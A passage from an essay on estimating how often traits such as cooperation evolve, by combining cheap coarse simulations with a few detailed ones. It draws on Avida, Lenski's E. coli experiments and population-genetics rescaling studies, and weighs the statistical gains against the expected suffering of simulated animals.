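But other results from Avida suggest that how often a trait evolves depends less on the details than any individual history does. Lenski and colleagues ran ten populations in each of 36 more environments, each of which left out the rewards for one or two of the simpler functions. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, or 34 percent, against 46 percent with all the rewards, and the difference could easily be due to chance. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations. So EQU evolved only when some simpler functions were also rewarded, but no particular one was necessary. A coarse model of cooperation might likewise get a few intermediate stages wrong and still give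 roughly the right frequency, while a model with no intermediate stages could be completely wrong.

Avida's programs also have no nervous systems and almost certainly can't suffer, so these were all coarse runs, even though the researchers could trace every mutation. The detail that mattered was how instructions in a genome interact, and a biologist can simulate gene interactions without simulating brains. Avida can't show whether neurons matter as much to the evolution of cooperation.

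### How far evolution repeats itself

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1989 that if we could replay the history of life, nothing like humans would be likely to evolve again. Blount, Lenski and Losos surveyed 51 relevant laboratory studies on 17 species and found that populations that start out identical usually reach similar fitness, but differ more in their other traits and still more in their genes. All twelve of Lenski's populations evolved faster growth and larger cells, often through mutations in the same genes, but rarely through the same change to the DNA.

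Selection can even erase differences that have already built up. In one experiment, researchers took a clone from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each clone, and grew them on maltose instead for 1,000 generations. The clones initially differed widely in fitness on maltose, but their descendants ended up with similar fitness.

Convergence also happens in nature. *Evolution*, an article arguing that evolution is as predictable as any other science, cites the rotating motor that drives bacterial flagella, which evolved separately in bacteria and archaea. But elephants, chameleons and octopuses each evolved only once. Blount, Lenski and Losos note that even for traits that evolved repeatedly, researchers rarely know how many other lineages faced the same conditions without evolving them, so they usually can't calculate how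 often those conditions produce the trait. Their review also concludes that repetition becomes less likely as lineages spend longer apart. This is discouraging for long simulations because most of the experiments were short.

Newer work hasn't settled the matter. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism and frequent historical contingency* reports both patterns. *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* (Patton, Meraz and colleagues, 2025) reports another case where the past restricted what *E. coli* could become.

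If evolution is so repeatable that nearly every history ends with the same level of cooperation, the biologist can answer her question with a handful of detailed runs, with or without coarse ones. If histories differ a lot, she needs many runs, but the coarse ones are then more likely to miss whatever made the detailed ones differ. A multifidelity design may therefore help least with the questions that would otherwise need the largest number of detailed runs.

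### How paired runs drift apart

Suppose a coarse and a detailed run have the same founders, weather and mutations. Sooner or later an animal will find food in one run and miss it in the other. It then breeds only in the run where it found food, its young compete with different neighbours, and the two populations begin to diverge.

In a chaotic system, small differences like this grow by a constant factor in each unit of time. If D0 is the typical gap between paired outcomes at the start, leaving aside any constant bias, and λ is the growth rate, then after t generations

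D(t) = D0 × e^(λt)

If both models' outcomes have variance σ², their correlation is

ρ(t) = 1 − D(t)²/(2σ²)

This example uses invented figures: a variance of 200, as in the earlier examples, and a starting gap of 0.1 percentage points that doubles every 100 generations. The last column gives the number of detailed runs she would need to match the precision of 1,000, even if coarse runs took no computing time.

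| Generation | Typical gap (points) | Correlation | Detailed runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.6 | 0.994 | 13 |
| 500 | 3.2 | 0.974 | 51 |
| 600 | 6.4 | 0.898 | 194 |
| 700 | 12.8 | 0.590 | 651 |

The design looks excellent at generation 400, but by generation 700 it saves only about a third of the detailed runs. Soon after, the correlation between paired runs reaches zero and the gap between them stops growing, because they are by then as different as two histories picked at random.

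Multilevel Monte Carlo has the same problem. It works well when the variance of the difference between neighbouring levels is small, and here that variance is D(t)². Researchers normally reduce it by making the coarser model more accurate, but in a chaotic system this keeps the runs correlated only slightly longer. Halving the starting gap delays every row of the table by 100 generations. For the correlation at 10,000 generations to match the one in the 500-generation row, the biologist would need a starting gap of about 10^-30 points. Once the runs are uncorrelated, the coarse runs save nothing, and an unweighted correction makes the estimate worse.

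Nobody knows how fast this happens in a detailed simulation of evolution, or whether it always happens. If selection keeps returning a population to a mixture of 40 percent sharers, a small gap between paired runs will shrink. The biologist can find out by plotting the gap against time in her pilot runs. She should run some pilots to the full length of the study, because she would have had no warning from a pilot that stopped at generation 400.

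### Averages and restarts

The biologist may still be able to use coarse runs after the paired histories have drifted apart if she measures a long-run average instead of the outcome in one generation. Suppose differences in climate between histories account for 150 of the variance of 200, and ups and downs within each history account for the other 50. The coarse and detailed runs still share the climate, but their ups and downs are now unrelated. In any one generation their correlation is 150/200, or 0.75, and she needs at least 438 detailed runs to match the precision of 1,000 detailed runs alone. If she averages over a period long enough to contain 50 independent ups and downs, their variance falls from 50 to 1. The correlation rises to 150/151, or 0.993, and she needs about 13 detailed runs.

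Averaging works only if populations keep moving back and forth. In Avida, once the logic function EQU had evolved, it lasted for the rest of the experiment because selection removed any program that lost it. If cooperation becomes permanent in the same way, the average over a long run mostly depends on when that happened, if it happened at all. The timing may depend on the chance events that paired runs no longer share.

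She could also keep the detailed runs short. She would pick 20 moments at random from her coarse runs, build a detailed population to match each, and run both models forward for 100 generations. In the example above, the typical gap would grow only from 0.1 to 0.2 points, so the runs would still be closely correlated. With 10,000 animals per generation, the 20 short runs would contain 20 million lives, as many as two full detailed runs. She could use them to measure how far the coarse model goes wrong per hundred generations at many stages of evolution.

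This is much like what Blount, Borland and Lenski did with their frozen bacteria, but they had complete living cells to restart from. The biologist has only a coarse description, such as how many animals share food and how old they are, and she has to invent brains to fit it. The details missing from that description could determine what evolves next. Someone who recorded only what the bacteria fed on would have seen no difference between generations 15,000 and 25,000, since neither used citrate, yet only the later bacteria could evolve to use it. As with sampled lives, any small error left after the corrections can also compound over ten thousand generations.

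### Innovations that twenty runs would miss

Drift isn't the only problem with a small detailed sample, because twenty runs may contain no example of a rare outcome. Suppose the biologist does 20 detailed runs and animals evolve to punish cheats in none of them. If p is the chance that punishment evolves in one run, the chance that it is absent from all 20 is (1 − p)^20. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

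(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

So punishment could evolve in about 14 percent of histories, and she could still plausibly see none. To lower that limit to 1 percent, she would need 299 runs in which punishment never evolves, or about three billion lives at ten million per run. To lower it to 0.1 percent, she would need about 3,000 such runs.

The coarse runs don't solve this by themselves. Suppose punishment evolves in 2 percent of 100,000 coarse runs but in none of the 20 that she also ran in detail. With a weight of 1, her estimate is

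0 + (2 − 0) = 2 percent

The method is still unbiased over many repeats of the study. But in this study the whole 2 percent comes from the coarse model. The detailed runs don't contradict that figure, but they add nothing else. If the true figure were 10 percent, she would still see no punishment in 20 runs about 12 percent of the time.

Running evolution in full detail a thousand times would probably produce an innovation with a 1 percent chance per run about ten times, and would let a researcher see how it happened. But this approach can also miss rare innovations, since one with a chance of one in ten thousand would probably not appear in a thousand runs.

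### Using coarse runs to find rare events

Engineers have the same problem when they estimate how often a bridge or an aircraft part fails, because nearly all of their simulations show it holding. Many of them use importance sampling, which means simulating the dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and then giving each of those results less weight. In multifidelity importance sampling, a coarse model finds the dangerous conditions. As *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* describes it, researchers run the coarse model many times, collect the inputs that led to failure, fit a probability distribution to them, and draw the inputs for their detailed runs from that distribution. The estimate is then the average, over the detailed runs, of

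(1 if the event happened, 0 if not) × (natural chance of those inputs / chance of drawing them)

The coarse model decides only where to look. The detailed model decides whether the event happened.

Suppose that in the coarse runs punishment evolves almost only in histories with long droughts, which make up 2 percent of all histories. The biologist does 100 detailed runs and gives 80 of them droughts. Each drought run gets a weight of 0.02/0.80, or 0.025, and each of the other 20 gets a weight of 0.98/0.20, or 4.9. If punishment evolves in 32 of the drought runs and none of the others, her estimate is

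32 × 0.025 / 100 = 0.8 percent

If punishment never evolves without drought, the standard error is about 0.12 percentage points. With ordinary random sampling, she would need about 5,800 detailed runs to match that. Her method may reduce suffering by less than it reduces the number of runs, since animals in a drought are probably hungrier than most.

The method goes wrong when the coarse model lacks a route that exists in the detailed one. Suppose punishment can also evolve without drought, in 1 percent of the other histories, through a kind of memory that animals in the coarse model lack. The true frequency is then about 1.8 percent. If the biologist trusts the coarse model completely and gives all 100 runs droughts, her estimate will average 0.8 percent, less than half the truth, and her results will show no sign of the error. Her sampling plan breaks the review's condition that any history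 that could really occur must have some chance of being drawn.

If she keeps 20 runs for histories without drought, the estimate is unbiased again but still unreliable. Those 20 runs have an 82 percent chance of missing the second route, in which case she will report about 0.8 percent. If one of them shows it, that run alone adds 4.9 points, and she will report about 5.7 percent. The possible estimates average 1.8 percent, but hardly any are near that figure. She can reduce the problem by giving more runs to histories that look unpromising in the coarse model, but this uses up much of the saving.

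Evolution is also harder to reweight than a bridge. A drought is one input, but an innovation may depend on a particular series of mutations over thousands of generations. The biologist can make a mutation more likely and correct for it with a weight, but the weights multiply. If she doubles the chance of each of ten necessary mutations, a history with all ten gets a weight of about a thousandth, while histories with fewer of them get much larger weights, and a few runs can dominate the estimate.

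Related methods divide a rare event into stages. In multilevel subset simulation, researchers first estimate how often a system gets partway to failure, then how often it goes on to fail, using more accurate models as it gets closer to failure. If a tenth of populations learn to recognise cheats, and a tenth of those go on to punish them, the biologist can estimate the two 10 percent chances far more easily than a single chance of 1 percent. This works if she can tell which populations are partway there. In the Avida lineage described above, the last step before EQU was the loss of a simpler function, so a researcher who kept only the programs with the most functions might have discarded the ancestors of those that evolved EQU.

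Researchers can also combine importance sampling with multilevel Monte Carlo. *Multilevel Importance Sampling for McKean-Vlasov Stochastic Differential Equation* (2022) explains that ordinary multilevel methods need vastly more computation as the event gets rarer. The paper shifts the sampling towards the rare event in the same way at every level of detail, which greatly reduces the variance. Its test case is a population of oscillators that tend to synchronise. They interact, as animals do, but they don't reproduce or evolve new traits.

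### Errors in the detailed model

Running everything in detail would remove all of these difficulties with coarse runs, but the results would still only describe the detailed model. The best argument for full detail, that small omissions can ruin a coarse model, also makes the detailed model harder to trust. If two programs out of 3,600 can determine what a population becomes, so might a slightly wrong mutation rate, a badly modelled hormone or a small error in a simulated brain.

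Adding more detail moves the approximation to a lower level but doesn't remove it. Someone could object that neurons behave as they do because of the molecules inside them, which a neuron-level simulation fills in statistically. On Drescher's assumptions, simulating the molecules as well would raise the computing time for one history of animal life from three weeks to about 30 million years. Everyone has to accept an approximation at some level and find out how much it matters.

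A defender can reasonably say that the detailed model only has to get the frequencies right, not each separate history, and that it has a better chance of doing so than hand-written rules. That is plausible, since its animals' behaviour comes from a copied nervous system and not from a researcher's guess. But researchers still have to choose the food supply, the predators, the diseases and the kinds of mutation that can occur, and Avida shows how much such choices can matter. Its programs followed the same rules in every environment, yet EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler functions earned rewards and in none of 50 when they didn't. A researcher who had seen only the second set might have concluded that EQU evolves in fewer than 6 percent of histories, when a different choice of rewards would have given her 46 percent. More runs in the same environment would have made her more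 confident of the lower figure.

Lenski and colleagues point out that digital organisms differ from living ones in their genetics, metabolism and surroundings, and that theirs reproduced asexually, which might change how quickly complex features evolve. A simulation with realistic brains would be closer to life in one respect but could still be wrong in the others.

If the biologist has enough computing time for a thousand detailed runs, she may therefore learn more by dividing them among ten versions of the detailed model, with different foods, predators and mutation rates, than by running one version a thousand times. If cooperation evolves in about 30 percent of histories, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points with a thousand runs of one version and 4.6 points with a hundred. A hundred runs of each version would still be enough to detect differences of 20 or 30 points between versions,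 if they exist, which running only one version could not reveal.

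## Whether a few detailed runs reveal a bias

If a coarse model puts cooperation 13 points too high, running it a million times won't reveal the error. The biologist can find it only by comparing coarse runs with detailed ones, and she wants to use as few detailed runs as she can. Nobody has compared simulations of evolution with and without nervous systems, but population geneticists have compared simulations of large populations with smaller, faster ones that stand in for them. An individual in these simulations is little more than a list of mutations, and nobody supposes that any of them are sentient. The comparison is still the closest real test, because geneticists could run the slower version a thousand times and then work out how many runs would have been enough.

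### Simulating a smaller population

The faster version uses the rescaling described earlier. A geneticist divides the population size and the number of generations by a factor Q, and multiplies the mutation rate, the recombination rate and the strength of selection by Q. With Q at 10, a population of 10,000 animals over 40,000 generations becomes 1,000 animals over 4,000 generations, so the run contains 4 million lives instead of 400 million. Here the rescaled run serves as the coarse run, and the unscaled run as the detailed one.

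The theory behind rescaling assumes weak selection, but rescaling makes selection stronger. Suppose one copy of a mutation gives an animal an advantage of 0.1 percent. The mutation then takes over the population about 0.2 percent of the time. With Q at 200, the advantage becomes 20 percent and the mutation takes over about 31 percent of the time. Dividing by 200 to undo the rescaling gives 0.157 percent, about a fifth too low.

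Uricchio and Hernandez (2013), in *Robust forward simulations of recurrent hitchhiking*, studied a related error. When a beneficial mutation takes over, it carries the DNA around it along, so the population loses variation nearby. An older formula by Wiehe and Stephan gives the share of variation that remains when this happens repeatedly:

r / (r + 2Ns × λ × 0.075)

Here r is the recombination rate, N the population size, s the advantage from one copy of a beneficial mutation, and λ the rate at which such mutations take over at each site. If r is 10^-8, λ is 10^-10 and 2Ns is 1,000, about 57 percent of the variation remains. Rescaling leaves Ns unchanged and multiplies r and λ by the same factor, so the formula predicts no error. Uricchio and Hernandez showed that simple rescaling can still distort the variation when s is large. They extended the theory to strong selection and used it to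 shrink the population as far as a chosen error tolerance allows.

That is the ideal way to choose a coarse model, because the researcher sets the acceptable error first and then calculates how coarse the model can be. The biologist has to measure the error from replacing a brain with a rule, because no theory gives it.

### Errors in ten models

In *Population size rescaling significantly biases outcomes of forward-in-time population genetic simulations* (2024), Dabi and Schrider measured the errors from rescaling in ten models. Eight used human-like settings, most with 10,000 individuals, and were rescaled with Q set to 2, 5, 10 and 20. These eight differed in their mix of neutral, harmful and beneficial mutations and in whether the population grew, shrank or stayed the same size. Dabi and Schrider ran all but one of them 1,000 times for each value of Q, and the remaining one 100 times.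 A typical unscaled run lasted 140,000 generations and contained 1.4 billion individuals, while a run with Q at 20 contained 3.5 million. At higher values of Q, some runs failed because fitness became infinite.

They recorded what share of mutations spread to the whole population, how long that took, how common mutations were in a sample of 100 individuals, and linkage disequilibrium, which measures how strongly mutations at different sites occur together. The table gives some of the average errors in percent. A positive number means the rescaled value was too high.

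| Model | Outcome | Q = 2 | Q = 5 | Q = 10 | Q = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds of mutation | Share of beneficial mutations that took over | −5.8 | −24 | −48 | −73 |
| | Share of harmful mutations that took over | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| | Frequency of neutral mutations | 2.6 | 13 | 29 | 44 |
| | Time for neutral mutations to take over | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | −3.4 |
| No beneficial mutations | Share of harmful mutations that took over | 4.3 | 23 | 63 | 141 |
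| | Time for neutral mutations to take over | −3.6 | −19 | −49 | −85 |
| Neutral mutations only | Time for neutral mutations to take over | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| | Linkage disequilibrium | 0.5 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 16 |
| One beneficial mutation among neutral ones | Time for the beneficial mutation to take over | −0.7 | 6.8 | 15 | 32 |

Dabi and Schrider call the biases substantial even at small values of Q. That description fits Q = 5 better than Q = 2, where few errors exceed 5 percent and many are near 1 percent. They think some rescaling will be acceptable for most purposes, since Q = 2 made the runs about three times as fast and Q = 5 about 14 times as fast.

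The errors were also hard to predict. Removing the beneficial mutations raised the error for harmful mutations from 0.1 to 141 percent, even though one might expect rescaling to be safer with less total selection. Doubling the population size in that model reduced the error in linkage disequilibrium at Q = 20 from 37 to 27 percent, but hardly changed the error in the time to take over.

More rescaling didn't always increase the error either. In simulations with all three kinds of mutation, neutral mutations took an average of 622 generations to take over in the unscaled runs. The rescaled averages were 628, 636, 634 and 601 at Q = 2, 5, 10 and 20. The average was slightly closer to the unscaled one at Q = 10 than at Q = 5, but the whole distribution of times was further off. A researcher who compared only averages might have chosen the worse setting.

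The other two models represented fruit flies, with a population of about 1.7 million. Dabi and Schrider didn't have the computing power to run these unscaled, so they compared values of Q from 50 to 200 with Q = 20, using a stretch of DNA only 10,000 base pairs long. With weak selection, the errors for neutral and beneficial mutations were mostly below 1 percent and never much above 3. When beneficial mutations had an advantage of 1 percent, they took 71 percent longer to take over at Q = 200 than at Q = 20. These figures leave out any error already present at Q = 20. In the weak-selection model, the summary lists the error for harmful mutations as zero at three of the four higher values of Q, but only because none took over and there was nothing to compare.

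### How many runs were enough

Dabi and Schrider then tested whether they could have measured the errors with fewer runs. They repeatedly drew random samples of 100 or 10 runs from their full sets and recalculated the errors. In both the model with all three kinds of mutation and the one without beneficial mutations, samples of ten gave similar errors in the averages, although individual samples varied more. Ten runs were less reliable for measuring changes in the shape of a distribution.

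The exception was the fruit fly model with strong selection. Samples of 100 runs reproduced only some of the errors, and samples of ten reproduced all of them less well. Dabi and Schrider attribute this to the short stretch of DNA they simulated, since a sample of individuals from one run had fewer than 20 mutations on average. Their conclusion that a few runs are enough for most models is therefore based on three models, and a few runs were enough for two of them.

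The results were good in those two because each run contained a lot of data. Dabi and Schrider also trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories, to tell rescaled runs from unscaled ones. With all three kinds of mutation and Q at only 2, a classifier given only the shares of neutral, harmful and beneficial mutations that took over correctly sorted about 100 percent of the runs it hadn't been trained on, so the two sets of runs must have hardly overlapped. If the outcomes were normally distributed, their averages would have to be at least four standard deviations apart, and a handful of runs would be enough to detect a gap that large. None of the three shares was off by more than 6 percent, but an error that is small in percentage terms can be easy to detect if the outcome hardly varies from run to run.

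The biologist's study is more like the exception. Each detailed run gives her one final percentage of cooperators, and in the earlier examples that percentage has a standard deviation of 14 points between histories. A bias of 3 points would be about a fifth of a standard deviation. If she recorded millions of acts of sharing in each run, she could measure precisely how cooperative that one history was, but she still wouldn't know how cooperative histories are in general.

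### Agreements and disagreements about rescaling

Three later papers continue the debate. Ferrari and colleagues (2025) argue that rescaling may introduce unintended background selection, the loss of neutral variation near harmful mutations as selection removes those mutations. Dabi and Schrider cite an earlier version of that work as support for their own finding. Marsh, Kaushik and Johri (2026) ran their own rescaled simulations, which Johri discusses with colleagues in a review of the theory.

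Johri and colleagues think researchers can often use theory to predict which results rescaling will preserve, while Dabi and Schrider conclude that nobody can yet predict exactly which outcomes will be wrong, or in which direction. Part of the disagreement comes from the strength of selection in their examples. In theory, rescaling preserves the time a beneficial mutation needs to take over, provided selection stays weak. In Dabi and Schrider's human-like models, beneficial mutations have an advantage of 5 percent, which becomes 100 percent at Q = 20. Selection is then no longer weak, so their 32 percent error there doesn't contradict the theory.

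The two papers also emphasise different outcomes. Johri and colleagues report that Marsh and colleagues found no deviations from the expected statistics around a beneficial mutation, even with large scaling factors. In Dabi and Schrider's model of a single beneficial mutation, the largest error was in how long the mutation took to spread through the whole population, while the frequencies of the neutral mutations around it were off by only 1.3 percent. A geneticist could therefore accept the rescaled runs for studying variation in DNA but not for studying the speed of evolution.

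For simulations without selection, Johri and colleagues cite *A community-maintained standard library of population genetic models* as evidence that rescaling leaves most statistics unaffected, while Dabi and Schrider cite it as evidence that rescaling can bias some of them. According to that paper, many measures of variation remain nearly unchanged, but subtle differences may appear, especially with selection. Dabi and Schrider's neutral model fits this well, since the times were almost exactly right and linkage disequilibrium was 16 percent too high at Q = 20.

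All sides agree that rescaling is risky when selection acts on many linked mutations. Johri and colleagues simulated a stretch of fruit fly DNA in which theory predicted that 74 percent of neutral variation would survive background selection. The simulations roughly matched this prediction with scaling factors of 100 and 200, but lost too much variation at 500 and 1,000. Johri and colleagues attribute the excess loss to the recombination problem described earlier. They also tried larger simulated populations, which often give the most informative comparison, but the runs with 25,000 and 50,000 individuals didn't finish in a reasonable time.

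Dabi and Schrider advise a small trial before the main study. The biologist has no theory to rely on instead, so she needs to know how large a bias her trial could miss.

### What a small sample can detect

Suppose the biologist runs n histories both coarsely and in detail and averages the differences. If both kinds of outcome have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, each difference has variance

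σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Let δ be the bias in units of σ. She wants only a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no bias, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a bias of size δ. For a normal distribution, that means δ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times the standard error, so she needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2(1 − ρ) / δ²

With ρ at 0.95, detecting a bias of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 20 pairs of runs, and detecting a bias of 0.05 takes about 314. Detecting a bias half as large takes four times as many detailed runs.

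| ρ | Pairs to detect a bias of 0.2σ (2.8 points) | 0.1σ (1.4 points) | 0.05σ (0.7 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 197 | 785 | 3,140 |
| 0.8 | 79 | 314 | 1,256 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 79 | 314 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 16 | 63 |

The smallest numbers of pairs are slightly too low, because the formula assumes the variance of the differences is known. If she estimates it from the same runs, she needs about 22 pairs instead of 20, and about six instead of four. The correlation is also uncertain. If she plans for 0.95 and it is really 0.88, she needs about 48 pairs to detect a bias of 0.2σ.

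So 20 pairs will probably reveal a bias of 3 points, but they have only an 11 percent chance of revealing one of 0.7 points. A bias of 0.7 points would hardly change her answer about whether cooperation is rare or common. But it could matter a great deal if she wants to know whether a drier climate raises cooperation by one point, unless the bias is the same in both climates and so cancels out.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the coarse model is unbiased, either. With two pairs, she would almost never find a significant difference. She can instead use an equivalence test, in which she decides in advance how much bias she could tolerate and accepts the coarse model only if the data rule out anything larger. To have an 80 percent chance of accepting a model that has no bias, she needs about 22 pairs if she can tolerate 0.2σ and about 343 if she can tolerate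 only 0.05σ, which is slightly more than before. But too small a sample now leads her to reject a good model instead of accepting a bad one.

### How a bias survives a check

Even with enough runs, the biologist could miss a bias by comparing the wrong outcomes. In Dabi and Schrider's model with all three kinds of mutation, the share of neutral mutations that took over was off by only 0.02 percent at Q = 20, and the share of harmful ones by 0.1 percent. A researcher who checked only those would have missed that beneficial mutations took over about a quarter as often as they should. The biologist might compare population size and age at death, which are easy to measure, but not how often cheats get food.

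She can avoid this by listing the outcomes before she sees any results, including the one her study is about. The list should be short, because if she tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5 percent level, she has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. She could test each at the 0.25 percent level instead, but would then need about 38 pairs rather than 20 to detect a bias of 0.2σ.

A check can also be run in a smaller or easier setting than the main study. Dabi and Schrider suggest that researchers who want to simulate whole chromosomes might first choose Q by testing it on shorter stretches of DNA. But the recombination error that Johri and colleagues describe is small in short stretches and grows with length, so a value of Q that passes this test could fail on the whole chromosome. Similarly, a coarse model might match ten generations of foraging in one valley and fail over a thousand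 generations in twenty valleys. The biologist should draw her test histories at random from those in the main study and run them at full size and full length. If she can't do that, she can test at several smaller sizes and see whether the bias grows, though she will still have to guess how large it is at full size.

Tuning the coarse model on the test runs can hide a bias completely. In the five invented histories, A to E, the coarse outcomes are too high by 15, 10, 20, 5 and 15 points. Suppose she runs A, C and D in detail, finds an average gap of 13.3 points, and lowers every coarse outcome by that much. The average gap in those three histories is now zero, as it would be however large the original bias was. She can test the tuned model only on histories she didn't use to tune it, such as B, where it is now 3.3 points too low, and E, where it is 1.7 points too high. Dabi and Schrider likewise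 trained their classifiers on 80 percent of the runs and tested them on the rest.

Held-out runs stop being a fair test if she keeps revising the model and testing it again. Suppose the coarse model has a bias of 0.2σ, and she tests it on 20 new pairs after each of five revisions that don't reduce the bias. Each test has a 20 percent chance of missing the bias, so there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of the five will miss it. If she stops at the first pass, she will probably approve a model that is no better than the one she started with. Reusing the same 20 pairs would be worse, because her revisions would gradually fit the quirks of those histories.

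She therefore needs to decide before the first test how many pairs she will run, how many revisions she will try and what she will do if they all fail. This stopping rule can allow her to stop early when the bias is obvious and so do fewer detailed runs. But if she tests at the usual 5 percent level after every four pairs, up to 20, the chance of a false alarm at some point rises to about 14 percent. Using a threshold of about 1.6 percent at each of the five tests brings the total back to 5 percent.

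### Checking the model or correcting the answer

All these safeguards are for a check used to accept or reject the coarse model. *Deleterious variation shapes the genomic landscape of introgression*, a study of how DNA spreads between populations that interbreed, describes a real example. The researchers compared scaling factors of 2, 5 and 10 with an unscaled simulation. All the rescaled versions differed slightly from it, but the researchers judged a factor of 5 reasonably accurate and used it for most of their simulations. They compared the outcome they cared about, the amount of DNA from interbreeding over time, but for only one population history, so the choice was less secure for the others.

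The correction for whole runs doesn't require any such decision. The biologist subtracts the average difference in her paired runs whether or not it is statistically significant, and her answer stays unbiased however wrong the coarse model is.

The correction also needs fewer detailed runs than a strict check. In the earlier example with ρ at 0.95, about 100 detailed runs gave an estimate as precise as 1,000 would alone, with a standard error of about 0.03σ. She would need 314 to be reasonably sure of noticing a bias of 0.05σ. The check needs more because it has to distinguish the bias from zero, whereas the correction only has to bring the answer close to the right value.

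Subtracting the average difference only when it is statistically significant loses the guarantee that the answer is right on average. Suppose the coarse runs are 1.4 points too high, and a researcher has 20 pairs of coarse and detailed runs with ρ at 0.95, plus enough coarse runs to know their average exactly. If she always subtracts the average difference, her answer is right on average and typically off by 1.0 point. If she tests first, the test will fail to detect the bias 71 percent of the time, and she will then report the coarse average unchanged. Over many repeats, her answers will average about 0.7 points too high and typically be off by 1.4. Testing first would be better if the coarse model had no bias, since her typical error would fall to about 0.5 points, but she can't know that in advance.

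The correction applies only to the statistic the biologist measured. Dabi and Schrider considered shifting rescaled results by the average error, but warn that this isn't enough, because rescaling also changes the shape of the distribution. If the biologist subtracts 13 points from every coarse run, she may get the right average level of cooperation and still be wrong about the share of histories that end with more than half the population cooperating. To correct that share, she has to compare it directly in the paired runs.

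A geneticist who accepts a coarse model could use it for later questions without further detailed runs, while a correction needs a new random sample each time the question or the conditions change. But an accepted model may fail under new conditions. If she had checked harmful mutations in Dabi and Schrider's model with all three kinds of mutation, she would have found an error of 0.1 percent at Q = 20. If she had then removed the beneficial mutations and relied on the same check, her figure would have been more than twice the true one.

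## How much suffering the designs save

Correcting coarse runs with detailed ones is a form of Reduction, Russell and Burch's term for using fewer animals to get information of a given amount and precision. If the biologist takes precision to mean the variance of her estimate, she has to find the fewest detailed runs that reach a fixed variance. Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, in *Optimal Model Management for Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimation*, worked out how best to divide runs among models of any kind. They note that the method also applies to experiments, expert opinions and lookup tables, as long as each uses some resource. They meant computing resources, which the biologist can again replace with expected suffering.

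Russell and Burch define Reduction as using fewer animals to get the same information, so a study that uses fewer but yields less information doesn't count. This requirement makes it hard to compare whole detailed runs with sampled lives.

### Totals for both designs

Drescher estimates that one detailed replay of animal evolution contains about 10^38 organism-seconds. A month is about 2.6 million seconds, so a million sampled one-month lives contain about 2.6 × 10^12 organism-seconds in total.

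| Plan | Organism-seconds in detail | Unbiased for the detailed model? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 detailed runs | 10^41 | Yes |
| 100 detailed runs, used to correct coarse runs | 10^40 | Yes |
| A million sampled lives | 2.6 × 10^12 | No |

The hundred detailed runs save 90 percent of the suffering, but they still replay 50 billion years of animal life. The million sampled lives contain as much experience as the animals alive on Earth accumulate in about a quarter of a nanosecond.

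The gap is so wide because these runs cover a whole biosphere. Each detailed run in the biologist's study contains ten million lives, so a hundred runs contain a billion, only a thousand times as many as the sample.

A fair comparison of the plans also depends on how accurate the sampled lives make her answer. If the rules she builds from them leave a bias of b points, more coarse runs won't remove it. When outcomes have a variance of 200, as in the earlier examples, her typical error is then the same as she would get from 200/b² detailed runs alone. That is 200 detailed runs for a bias of 1 point, about 22 for a bias of 3 points, and about one for a bias of 13 points.

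Simulating only a sample of lives in detail could avoid nearly all the suffering or give a useless answer, and a researcher can't tell which without running some whole simulations in detail.

She can also combine the designs. Suppose she uses the million lives to improve her coarse model's rules, and this raises its correlation with detailed runs from 0.90 to 0.95. She then needs about 100 detailed runs, instead of 194, to match the precision of 1,000. At the scale of a biosphere, the million lives would add about 10^12 organism-seconds and avoid nearly 10^40. Better rules might not raise the correlation that much, since some of the difference between paired runs comes from chance events that they don't share.

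### Building the suffering ratio

These totals leave out the coarse runs. The hundred-run plan includes about 30,600 of them, and if each contains ten million simple organisms, those organisms outnumber the detailed animals by about 300 to one. If a coarse organism suffered 1/300 as much as a detailed animal, counting the coarse runs would double the total.

Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, gives a formula the biologist can adapt. He multiplies an agent's sentience by the intensity of its emotion and by how long the emotion lasts. Intensity is relative to what is typical for that agent, and sentience is a matter of degree, so in one of his examples a human counts as 1 and a fly as 0.01. Someone who thinks that sentience is all or nothing can use the probability of sentience instead. For a whole run, the biologist also multiplies by the number of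 organisms:

expected suffering = probability of sentience × intensity × duration × number of organisms

The suffering ratio w is this figure for a coarse run divided by that for a detailed run. Suppose she gives the coarse organisms a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sentient and the detailed ones a 1 in 2 chance, and guesses that a coarse organism's experience would be a tenth as intense. If both runs have the same number of organisms living equally long, w is (0.001 / 0.5) × 0.1, or 0.0002. If her coarse model tracks a few thousand groups instead of millions of individuals, w could be thousands of times smaller, unless the groups stand for individuals that count separately.

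General doubts about machine sentience don't reduce w. For example, a 50 percent chance that no computer can feel anything would halve the expected suffering in both kinds of run, leaving the ratio the same. w falls only if there is reason to think that a simulated brain feels more than a simple rule does.

An unlikely high value can also dominate. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that a coarse run involves a ten-thousandth of the suffering in a detailed run, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it involves a tenth. For a detailed run with the same suffering in both cases, her ratio is

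0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

That is a hundred times the value she thinks most likely, so she has to take seriously a view of simple minds that she probably rejects.

### Whether simple organisms matter

In *Do Video-Game Characters Matter Morally?*, Tomasik argues that animals and computer-controlled game characters differ only in degree. Many characters have goals, track their own health, and act to protect it. He compares human sentience to a boulder and a present-day character's to a grain of sand. He thinks the characters matter a tiny amount, perhaps about as much as plants. The biologist's foragers, which have an energy store and a few rules about sharing, are not very different from these characters.

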